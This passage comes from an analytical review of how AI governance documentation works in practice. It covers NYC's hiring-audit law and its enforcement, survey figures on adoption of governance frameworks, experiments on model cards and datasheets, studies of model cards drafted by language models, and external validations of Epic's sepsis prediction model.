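
The study does not show that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may use tools that the law does not cover. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

An employer needs an audit if it gives a tool's score 40 percent of the weight in its hiring decisions and gives experience and an interview 30 percent each. If it lowers the score's weight to 32 percent and raises the other two to 34 percent each, it no longer needs one, although the software is the same and the scores may still decide who gets the job. Employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit and do not have to publish that decision. Of the 26 employers that completed the team's survey, 23 said the law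 did not apply to them.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may have no such tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it chose not to publish, may have sent the notice privately, or may have posted the documents where the students did not find them. Only some of these are breaches, but an outsider who finds no document cannot tell which reason applies. The paper calls this "null compliance".

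As a result, researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot calculate a compliance rate, because they do not know how many employers the law covers. Wright and colleagues recommend defining the law's scope by a tool's purpose, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it. They also want employers to publish audits in a standard format in one central repository. This would be simple and would at least save job seekers from having to search for the audits. Changing the scope matters more, because a repository would still not show which employers should be in it.

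The published results may also give too favourable a picture. The 18 employers' 13 different reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine of these, about 2 percent, were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though its reasons are unclear.

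Employers have a financial motive for keeping bad results private. The penalty for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.75 could help federal regulators or private plaintiffs bring a much more expensive case. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client that breaking the city's law is the smaller financial risk. This does not prove that employers hid bad results on a large scale, but the published ratios are poor evidence of how fair hiring tools are in general.

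Small groups are often missing as well. City rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, and the reports omitted 20 percent of impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. The rule has a sound statistical rationale, because a ratio based on a handful of applicants means very little, but it leaves candidates from small groups with no information.

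A later count suggests that publication remained rare. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every audit publicly available by early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. This figure has the same limitation, since some of the other 98 percent may have had no duty to publish.

### The State Comptroller's audit

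In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how well the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found 17 potential cases, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports.

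This is better evidence of actual breaches than the students' search, because the auditors could compare their findings with the department's own. It is still not conclusive, since the 17 cases are only potential violations and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole city. The comparison is more informative about the department's enforcement than about employers' compliance, because two sets of officials looked at the same companies and reached very different results.

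DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller concluded enforcement was "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, states that the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Wright and colleagues had already described this problem as outside researchers. A system that relies on complaints can hardly solve it, because candidates who do not know a tool screened them have no reason to complain.

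The auditors made 13 recommendations, and the department agreed to adopt most of them. More active checks should catch some employers that ignore the law, but they will do less about those that interpret its scope narrowly. Addressing that problem would probably require the city to change the definition. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the city council has since ordered a study of how automated tools affect employees. Illinois has gone further than New York City in one respect. Its amended human rights law, in force since January 2026, requires employers to give notice about AI and also prohibits its discriminatory use in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

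Local Law 144 seems to have changed some employers' behaviour. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether this helped candidates depends on how fairly the human recruiters who took over treated them, and employers do not have to audit those recruiters.

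## Who uses the frameworks: evidence from surveys and interviews

NIST does not certify users of the AI RMF, so there is no official list of them. Researchers can ask organisations what they do or search for documents the organisations have published, and the two methods produce very different figures.

### Surveys of organisations

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has the best recent survey figures, from a poll of business leaders conducted jointly with the consulting firm McKinsey. In the poll, 33 percent of respondents said the NIST AI RMF influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 36 percent said ISO/IEC 42001 did. More respondents named the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (60 percent), and the AI Act (43 percent). The previous year's survey did not include the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 as options, so there are no earlier figures to compare for either.

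McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) uses survey responses from about 500 organisations, collected between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment, and none were in China. People in such jobs are more likely than most managers to know NIST's AI RMF, so the share among all businesses that use AI is probably lower. Even a random sample of 500 would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the survey does not establish that ISO/IEC 42001 is more influential than the AI RMF.

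Citing a framework as an influence is also much easier than carrying it out, so the 33 percent could include managers who only skimmed NIST's chapter on governance before drafting a policy.

The share of respondents whose organisations had no responsible AI policies fell from 24 to 11 percent in a year, though a policy can be anything from a page of principles to a detailed set of procedures. Twenty-five percent of respondents credited their policies with reducing AI incidents, while 20 percent saw no significant effect. The reported reduction seems to be based more on impressions than on counts, since only 8 percent of organisations reported any incident in either year, and among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent.

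The figure for the AI RMF is much lower in companies' public statements. *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) used a language model to search the public documents of 2,972 companies, spot-checked at least 10 percent of the sample and invited companies to correct the results. It found that 13 percent of the companies publicly claimed to follow a formal AI governance framework. (One page of the report gives 28.7 percent, but 13 percent fits the accompanying statement that nearly nine in ten companies commit to no framework.) Of the companies that claimed to follow one, 12 percent cited the AI RMF, which is about 1.6 percent of the whole sample, or fewer than 50 companies.

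The 1.6 percent figure is not an adoption rate, because a company can follow the framework without announcing it. The same caution applies to the finding that only 2.7 percent of companies reported a formal registry of their AI models, while 40 percent reported oversight by the board or a committee. A registry is mainly useful to a company's own staff, and few companies have a reason to mention it in an annual report.

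*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) reports a third survey, conducted in February and March 2024, of senior executives at 1,000 companies, nearly all with annual revenue of $500 million or more. The study scored each company separately on organisational measures, such as governance structures and risk processes, and on operational ones, such as reducing bias in particular systems. Nine percent of companies reached the top level on the organisational scale and 0.8 percent on the operational scale, but none reached it on both. Reuel and colleagues conclude that formal structures exist but implementation lags behind.

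That is plausible, but the researchers' scoring exaggerates the gap between organisational and operational measures. A company could earn 25, 50 or 75 points out of 100 for a partly developed organisational process, while an operational measure earned 100 points if it was fully in place and none otherwise. The researchers also acknowledge that executives may describe their companies generously.

### Who writes the documents, and when

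Interviews give a better idea of what documentation work involves. For *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners and concluded that an organisation has to decide why it documents its models, how it will do so and what it will record. Deciding why seems to have been particularly difficult. At Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML, The Value of ML Documentation Webinar* (2021), Chang said that one of the biggest challenges was convincing organisations that documentation creates value.

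Practice has probably improved since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025, most of them based on interviews. In studies up to 2022, teams often kept no records relevant to responsible AI, or left them to motivated individuals. For example, *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) found that records of data were piecemeal and had little connection to fairness or transparency. More recent studies describe standard procedures and designated staff. Two of them found organisations building high-level frameworks, including the AI RMF, into their own processes.

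Some of this improvement may come from whom researchers interviewed. As companies created specialist jobs in responsible AI, researchers could recruit more specialists, who would naturally report more organised work. The studies also lean heavily towards the United States. Of the 161 studies, 130 included participants from there and only nine included anyone from Asia.

Responsibility for the documents often remains unclear. In the AI Index survey, specialist staff had primary responsibility for AI governance at 17 percent of organisations, up from 14 percent, and nobody was in charge of it at 5 percent. McKinsey found that organisations with specialist staff or an internal audit or ethics team in charge averaged 2.6 on its four-point maturity scale, compared with 1.8 where no function was clearly accountable. But the scale measures governance, so some of that difference follows from how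 maturity is defined.

Who writes a model card affects what it contains. Hugging Face's *User Studies* notes that managers who write a card may be detached from the people who built the model, while engineers may emphasise only certain kinds of information. The eight participants in its study, who had technical, legal and business jobs, found the sections on uses and on limitations and risks the hardest to write. This difficulty may help explain why so many published cards contain little about limitations, and reluctance may be another reason. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites an earlier qualitative study in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented.

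When a team writes its documentation matters, because people forget why they made early choices. Many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed call for teams to record how they framed the problem and chose their data, as well as the final test results. In a field study by Passi and Jackson, teams that had not properly recorded how they chose features and metrics later had trouble explaining their models' outputs. If the hypothetical lender writes its model card in the week of release, it can copy the error rates from the latest test, but its staff may no longer know why somebody removed a variable a year earlier.

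### Rewards and upkeep

Before 2023, employers rarely rewarded documentation. Deng and colleagues cite more recent studies in which good documentation for continuous testing counted towards some practitioners' performance targets, which kept them documenting even though it was laborious. This is encouraging, though a badly designed target could reward the number of documents more than their usefulness.

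Responsible AI work remains short of money and time. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention companies giving it lower priority than other AI development. Start-ups have particular difficulty because they have few staff to spare and may be worried about surviving the year. Practitioners in several studies say that existing and expected regulation is one of the more effective arguments for a budget, so the postponement of the EU's high-risk rules may have weakened their case.

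Practitioners also struggle to keep documents current when models change quickly. If the lender retrained its model every month, the intended-use section might stay correct for years, but staff would need to check the error rates, training dates and perhaps the threshold each time. CDT (2024) points out that tailoring documents to different readers adds to this work.

Automation can help with the parts that change most. A program can copy new error rates into a card after every test, and language models can now draft whole cards. But fully automating a card would skip the reflection that Gebru and colleagues valued in datasheets. A sensible compromise would be to automate the figures and have the people who made the decisions write down their reasons.

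### A simulated test of the AI RMF

Even well-kept records are of little use if nobody with authority acts on them. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) explored this problem in consumer lending using a simulation, without observing a real organisation. GPT-5.5, a language model, played every employee, and a language model also scored the answers.

Each prompt gave the model one of four roles: enterprise executive, line executive, middle manager or system owner. It also specified one of two systems, either a conventional model that scored the risk of loan applications or a "copilot", a language model that helped human underwriters assess them. The prompt then presented one of three hard cases: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a legally protected group, or staff gradually changing how they used the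 system and relying on it too much. Each of the 24 combinations was answered five times, giving 120 answers.

All 120 answers received full marks for understanding the role, translating the framework into tasks for that role and identifying who was responsible for what. The answers differed by role in whether the work they described would be useful at other levels of the organisation and reach someone who could act on it. An answer showed "governance value" if the work would improve the organisation's ability to notice problems, make decisions or correct mistakes.

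| Answers with full marks, out of 30 per role | Enterprise executive | Line executive | Middle manager | System owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful to other levels | 30 | 23 | 6 | 4 |
| Connected to authority | 30 | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Governance value | 30 | 18 | 6 | 3 |

The scorer also judged whether the framework fitted the system as staff actually used it, and whether the proposed work would plausibly make harm less likely or less serious.

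| System | Hard case | Answers | Full fit | Governance value | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | Weak justification | 20 | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Scoring model | Disparity | 20 | 20 | 13 | 8 |
| Scoring model | Changed use | 20 | 20 | 6 | 3 |
| Scoring model | All | 60 | 60 | 27 | 17 |
| Copilot | Weak justification | 20 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Copilot | Disparity | 20 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Copilot | Changed use | 20 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
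| Copilot | All | 60 | 33 | 30 | 5 |

Governance value was about as common for the copilot as for the scoring model, but it led to risk reduction much less often. For the scoring model, 17 of the 27 answers that showed governance value also showed risk reduction. For the copilot, 5 of 11 did where the framework fitted fully, and none of 19 did where it did not. Simons and Broniatowski explain that a scoring model has familiar points of control, such as thresholds and validation results. A copilot's risks depend more on how underwriters read its text and how much they trust it, which is harder to monitor and correct.

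The scoring rules make the role results less surprising, because they required a connection to someone with authority, and executives have authority by definition. The rules also treated risk reduction as a step beyond governance value, which explains why risk reduction never appeared without governance value. Every prompt included the AI RMF, so the simulation cannot show whether answers would have been worse without it. The reported p-values describe how consistently the language models answered, not how likely real managers are to behave this way.

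The simulation is most useful for suggesting questions to ask a real lender. For example, if the lender's data scientists notice that loan officers now approve almost everything the system recommends, whom do they tell, and can that person change the procedure? Simons and Broniatowski recommend that NIST's guidance link each activity to the decision it should improve and to someone with the authority to act. This would partly make up for how little NIST, in its framework, asks organisations to record about their decisions.

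### Paperwork as a ritual

Critics worry that using these frameworks can become a ritual performed for auditors. The best-known version of this argument comes from the accounting professor Michael Power. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Power argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's control systems more than the work those systems are supposed to control. In his account, organisations then learn to produce whatever auditors can check, and a successful audit reassures outsiders whether or not the work has improved. ISO/IEC 42001 is open to this criticism because its certificates cover only an organisation's processes.

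There is some evidence that AI companies treat assessments of their models as a formality. Practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed feared that their work was turning into a "check-the-box" exercise, usually because they lacked the time to do it properly. In a 2023 study by Balayn and others, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. A document listing those results would look thorough despite this lack of understanding. Studies of finance, human resources and healthcare found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or expertise to do it.

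There is also evidence, though less of it, that practitioners make real use of such tools. Practitioners in a 2023 study by Yildirim and others said that a written design guide from Google had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. In a 2024 study by Madaio and others, data scientists and product managers rewrote the items on a fairness checklist to suit their own work, which they would have had little reason to do if they saw it as a formality. Some teams now keep databases of failures reported by users and consult them to learn how their systems behave in different settings.

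New York City's audit requirement also seems to have changed decisions. Some employers stopped using automated hiring tools, though they may have done so more to avoid the paperwork than to avoid bias. Most of the other examples are practitioners' own accounts, and only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, so this evidence cannot show how often a written record changes a decision.

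Records written only to satisfy an auditor can still be useful later. If a lender's validation report gives the error rates for each group and names the manager who accepted them, an investigator can use it even if nobody at the lender read it at the time. But that helps only after applicants have been harmed. To find out whether the lender uses its reports before then, an examiner could ask for cases in which a report led it to reject a model version, change a threshold or restrict how a model was used. If the lender had produced reports for years and could not name one such case, the examiner would have reason to doubt that it used them.

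## Does documentation change what people notice and decide? Evidence from experiments

If a lender could name a model version it rejected after reading a validation report, that would be good evidence that it uses its reports, but weaker evidence that the report changed the decision, because careful organisations probably write better documents and also make better decisions. Experiments can separate the effect of a document from the effect of an organisation's carefulness by randomly giving some people a document, or a tool for writing one, and comparing them with people who work without it.

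The early experiments are mostly small. Some test the effect of writing a document, and others the effect of reading one.

### Prompting developers as they write

*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) introduces DocML, a tool that displays the sections of a model card beside a developer's code. Developers can hover over a section's title to see what belongs in it, and they get a warning if they export a card with empty sections. The tool also links parts of the card to the code they describe.

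Sixteen people who had built and shared models before took part in a controlled experiment on DocML. Eight, chosen at random, used DocML and the other eight used an ordinary programming notebook. Both groups learned about model cards, then spent about 20 minutes on each of two tasks: choosing between two models and completing the card, and building a new model and updating the card. The card they started with was incomplete and contradicted the code in three places.

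Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and nobody in the other group did. However, a technical fault kept one of the three from opening DocML until the end of the second task, so DocML may not have prompted all three additions. Even counting all three, the evidence is weak, because a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five if DocML had no effect.

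DocML did not make the cards more accurate. Each person's task included three planted errors, and the eight people using DocML corrected 9 of their 24, while the eight without it corrected 10. DocML helped more with keeping records consistent. In the first task, six of the eight people with DocML kept the card in line with the notes in their code, compared with two of the eight without it.

Bhat and colleagues point out that a laboratory is a poor place to test such prompts, because they had just reminded both groups about model cards. The effect could be larger in a company where developers rarely think about documentation, or it could fade as developers get used to dismissing the warnings. The experiment also compared only what people wrote and did not test whether they built better models as a result.

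### Engineers reading a datasheet

For the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) ran a controlled experiment with 23 people who worked with or studied machine learning. Boyd gave them a deliberately troubling assignment in which a chain of jewellery stores wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. All participants received 171 photographs, about 71 percent of them of men and 89 percent of white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Everyone had about 25 minutes to plan an approach while thinking aloud, then answered interview questions that became gradually more direct about ethics.

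| First mention of an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, during the task | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Participants | 11 | 12 |

The rate of unprompted mentions was 64 percent with the datasheet and 33 percent without it. The difference is large, but with so few participants, chance alone would produce one at least as large about 22 percent of the time.

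All 12 people without a datasheet eventually raised an issue, so they were evidently able to see the problems. The datasheet seems mainly to have affected whether people raised issues before anyone asked. This could matter a good deal at work, where engineers usually have no interviewer asking them about ethics.

The datasheet also made the task easier because Boyd had included a note that the photographs were mostly of white people and men, so some participants only had to read about the problem. But in three of the six times Boyd counted the datasheet prompting someone to raise an issue, the person was reading technical material, such as how the photographs were selected. This gives some support to the idea that plain facts about a dataset can start people thinking about ethics.

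Participants' spoken plans were the study's closest measure of their decisions. Four people suggested replacing the dataset, and all four had the datasheet. Boyd tentatively suggests that more detailed information gave them the confidence to judge the data unsuitable. Noticing a problem did not always lead to a sensible solution. One participant, who had no datasheet, looked for a way to darken the skin of people in the existing photographs. Many participants worried about privacy, but only two considered doing anything about it.

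Ten of the eleven people with a datasheet opened it without encouragement. This is promising, although they knew a researcher was recording their screens, and three initially put it aside because it was long. Another participant was somewhat reassured just by the datasheet's existence, because they thought someone had probably already discussed the ethical concerns. That participant went on to read it critically, but a busier engineer might not have read it.

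### Interactive model cards

In *Interactive Model Cards*, a design study rather than a controlled experiment, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) asked what would make a card useful to analysts with no formal training in machine learning. They first showed ten experts an ordinary card for a model that classifies text as positive or negative, along with a mock-up of an interactive one. All ten doubted that untrained analysts would understand the ordinary card or know how to act on it.

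The team then built a working version that let users type in their own sentences and see results for different groups, and that warned them when a group was too small for its result to be reliable. Such warnings address a mistake made by one of the experts, who had thought the model performed well for a group before noticing how few examples there were.

Twenty analysts explored the ordinary card, watched a demonstration of the interactive one and then tried it. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four complained of too much information.

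Participants' opinions were favourable, but they all saw the ordinary card first, and the researchers asking for their opinions had designed the new one. The new card also had plainer language and a better layout, and participants preferred it even without the interactive parts. Rewriting ordinary cards might therefore provide much of the benefit with far less work. Crisan and colleagues did not compare how well the two cards helped analysts choose a model or spot a bad prediction.

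### How a stated accuracy figure affects trust

The largest experiments tested one line of a model card, the accuracy figure. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 1,994 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person predicted whether 40 speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

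The researchers randomly assigned people to groups that were told the model was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate on earlier data, or were told nothing. All the figures were true, because they had built four models that differed in overall accuracy but gave identical predictions for these 40 cases. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right in 80 percent of the cases so far.

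The model's stated accuracy significantly affected how often people adopted its answer and how much they said they trusted it. The effect was smaller after people had seen how the model performed. In a second experiment, stated accuracy still had an effect after people saw the model get every case right, but at most a very small one after they saw it get only 55 percent right. In a third experiment, the accuracy people observed affected their trust regardless of the stated accuracy.

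So a number on a card can change decisions without improving them. If the original lender reported 90 percent accuracy, loan officers at the second bank might defer to the model more often, even though it could be much less accurate for their younger customers. They would also have trouble discovering this, because they may wait years to see whether a borrower defaults, and they never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The speed-dating participants got feedback within minutes, so a misleading figure could influence lending for much longer than it did in the experiment.

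Experience is also an imperfect guide. The participants adjusted their trust after only 20 cases, and a model that gets 16 of 20 right could have a true accuracy between about 58 and 92 percent. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) call it potentially irrational to rely too heavily on so few cases.

Their own randomised experiment used the same speed-dating task but also showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy again affected trust. The model's confidence affected how likely people thought a prediction was to be correct, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. This supports the earlier finding, though not independently, because the two studies share an author, a task and a source of participants. Neither study tested professionals making serious decisions. Yin and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents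 for each correct answer. This made no significant difference, but they caution that much higher stakes might.

It is also unclear whether more detail would help. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) tested how people with different levels of mathematical and technical knowledge respond to model recommendations. It noted that nobody had yet shown conclusively whether the kind of information in model cards is useful, or to whom. Rechkemmer and Yin report that its participants sometimes followed a wrong recommendation even when the accompanying information gave them reason to doubt it.

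Buyers may also focus on the wrong details. Yin and colleagues describe a study by Kennedy and others in which people chose between invented models for predicting reoffending. Participants paid most attention to the size of the training data, who made the model and its stated accuracy. They less often considered whether the training data were relevant, which is probably what the second bank most needs to know.

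### Model cards written by language models

Two studies from 2026 tested the quality of cards that language models had drafted.

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* covers 48 popular Hugging Face models with unusually long cards. In the first test, a language model sorted the existing text into a standard template, and people checked the results. The typical reorganised card retained about 94 percent of the original information, but 10 percent of all sections contained something invented or misread. These errors were most common in the sections on intended users and ethical considerations, occurring in 15 of the 48 cards for each section. In ten cards, the ethics section repeated the template's instructions. In other cards, the language model made up reasons for the developers' choice of data.

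In the second test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new cards from each model's files and, where available, its research paper. A panel of language models judged 26 of the 48 cards (54 percent) entirely correct. Each of the other cards had one to three faulty sections out of 34. About 60 percent of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong dataset size, and about 23 percent were unsupported guesses. Most of the remainder were citations that the judges could not verify or that conflicted with another source.

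These figures need some caution because one of the two main judges was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, and nobody checked the verdicts against the files by hand. The judges also saw only the files that each card cited, so they could tell whether a statement matched its source but not whether the card had left out something important.

A count of empty sections gives a better idea of what automation can and cannot add.

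| Section | Empty in original cards, out of 48 | Empty in generated cards, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary intended uses | 0 | 0 |
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Decision thresholds | 45 | 33 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 | 41 |

Nearly all the cards, regardless of who wrote them, lacked results for combinations of groups, which Mitchell and colleagues considered essential. A language model can find results that developers left out of their card, but only if someone ran the tests.

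The second study, *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It had ten language models write cards for 2,541 models and datasets using only the research papers, then compared these cards with reference cards based on the papers, code repositories and Hugging Face pages. Three other language models graded a sample of 500 on a five-point scale.

The best performer, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.55 for model cards but omitted about 21 percent of the fields in the reference cards. Across all ten language models, coverage was above 70 percent for explicit facts such as model details and below 50 percent for ethical considerations and maintenance. Giving the best performer the additional sources barely helped.

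Language models also wrote the reference cards. Two human experts rated a sample of 100 at about 4.1 out of 5 on average. The winning model had selected the evidence for the reference cards, and one of the three graders came from the same model family. These two connections may have biased the results in its favour. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to review.

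Newer language models outperform the ones used in both studies, so simple factual errors are probably less common now. But if the lender's staff never recorded why they made a choice, even a better model can only leave the entry blank or guess. A plausible guess is worse than a blank because readers can't see that the reason is missing.

Automation could also undo the effect Bhat and colleagues hoped for. Their tool warns developers about an empty ethics section so that they think about what to put in it. If a language model filled the section with a fluent paragraph, the warning would never appear. Neither study of generated cards tested whether developers notice fewer problems when they approve a draft than when they write their own. This experiment would be fairly easy to run, and the result would help organisations decide which sections to automate.

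### Benefits to affected people

These experiments measured the contents of cards, engineers' remarks, analysts' opinions and trust in a model's predictions. None measured whether documentation benefited an affected person. A card would help the refused applicant only if it led someone to notice a problem, that person acted on it, and the action improved her treatment. The experiments on writers and engineers offer weak evidence for the first step and very little for the others.

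The closest evidence comes from outside audits. Crisan and colleagues cite research in which companies named in a public audit reduced the bias of their products more than other companies did. But a public audit pressures a company in a way that its own model card does not.

A lender could test the whole sequence using past applicants whose repayment records it already has. It could ask loan officers to decide these cases again with the model's help, and give half of them a card showing that the model wrongly refuses 15 percent of younger applicants in group B who repay. If the officers with the card refused fewer of these applicants without approving many more who defaulted, the card would have helped the kind of people it describes. The test would leave out everyone the lender had originally refused. The card could also make decisions worse, for example if officers saw an overall accuracy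 of 90 percent and stopped questioning the model.

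## Documentation compared with what happened: three cases

Outsiders can sometimes check documentation against real events by comparing a developer's figures with a model's later performance, or a model's release date with the date of its documentation. These checks are rougher than experiments.

### A sepsis model in US hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. It is hard to recognise early, when treatment helps most. Epic Systems, whose electronic record software serves more than half of US hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

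Epic's documentation reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model would have an AUC of 1, and random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked this at the University of Michigan's hospital. An external validation is a test of a model by people other than its developer, on data from the place of use. They analysed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested. Their published totals imply these counts:

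| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. Only 12 percent of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. An alert could have helped most when a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, but the model flagged only 183 such patients, 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

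### How both figures could be right

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply inconsistently. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

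Timing probably mattered more. Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model tested this way gets credit for detecting sepsis that doctors already suspect. The hypothetical lender would make a similar mistake if it tested its default model on data that included calls from debt collectors. The model would look excellent in testing, but no such calls exist when someone applies for a loan.

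University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that measured this effect at the same hospital, using records of 77,000 adults. Epic's model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62 percent when they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 percent when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture. All three figures are accurate, but a doctor who wants early warning needs the last one, which is barely better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

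Patients also differ between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The highest equals the top of Epic's range, so at some hospitals the model may well have performed as Epic reported.

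The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common sepsis is, even if the model behaves identically everywhere. At Michigan, the model flagged 33 percent of patients with sepsis and raised no alert for 83 percent of those without it. Sepsis occurred in about 7 percent of stays, and 12 percent of alerts were correct. In a hypothetical ward where 20 percent of patients had sepsis, the same two rates would make about 33 percent of alerts correct. If only 2 percent had it, about 4 percent would be correct.

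A good model card could have warned buyers about some of this. Someone who read that Epic dated sepsis from the clinician's first action could have guessed that the AUC overstated how well the model would give early warning. But they would have had to test the model on local patients to find out by how much.

### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, which customers should do before using it. It also said that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67 percent of cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. Refitting the model to local data might have helped, so Epic's first objection is stronger.

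Epic also denied that the model was secret. Hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and a customer website contained accuracy figures. The Michigan team had complained of "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Both descriptions seem fair, since customers had access but the public did not. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* adds that hospitals could use the tool without prior review by the Food and Drug Administration, and that nobody had to report its failures centrally. According to Pew, Epic also objected that the researchers had overlooked two published studies of the model.

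Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that development had started in February 2021, before the Michigan study was published in June. The study may have influenced the work, but it did not prompt Epic to begin it.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

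| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

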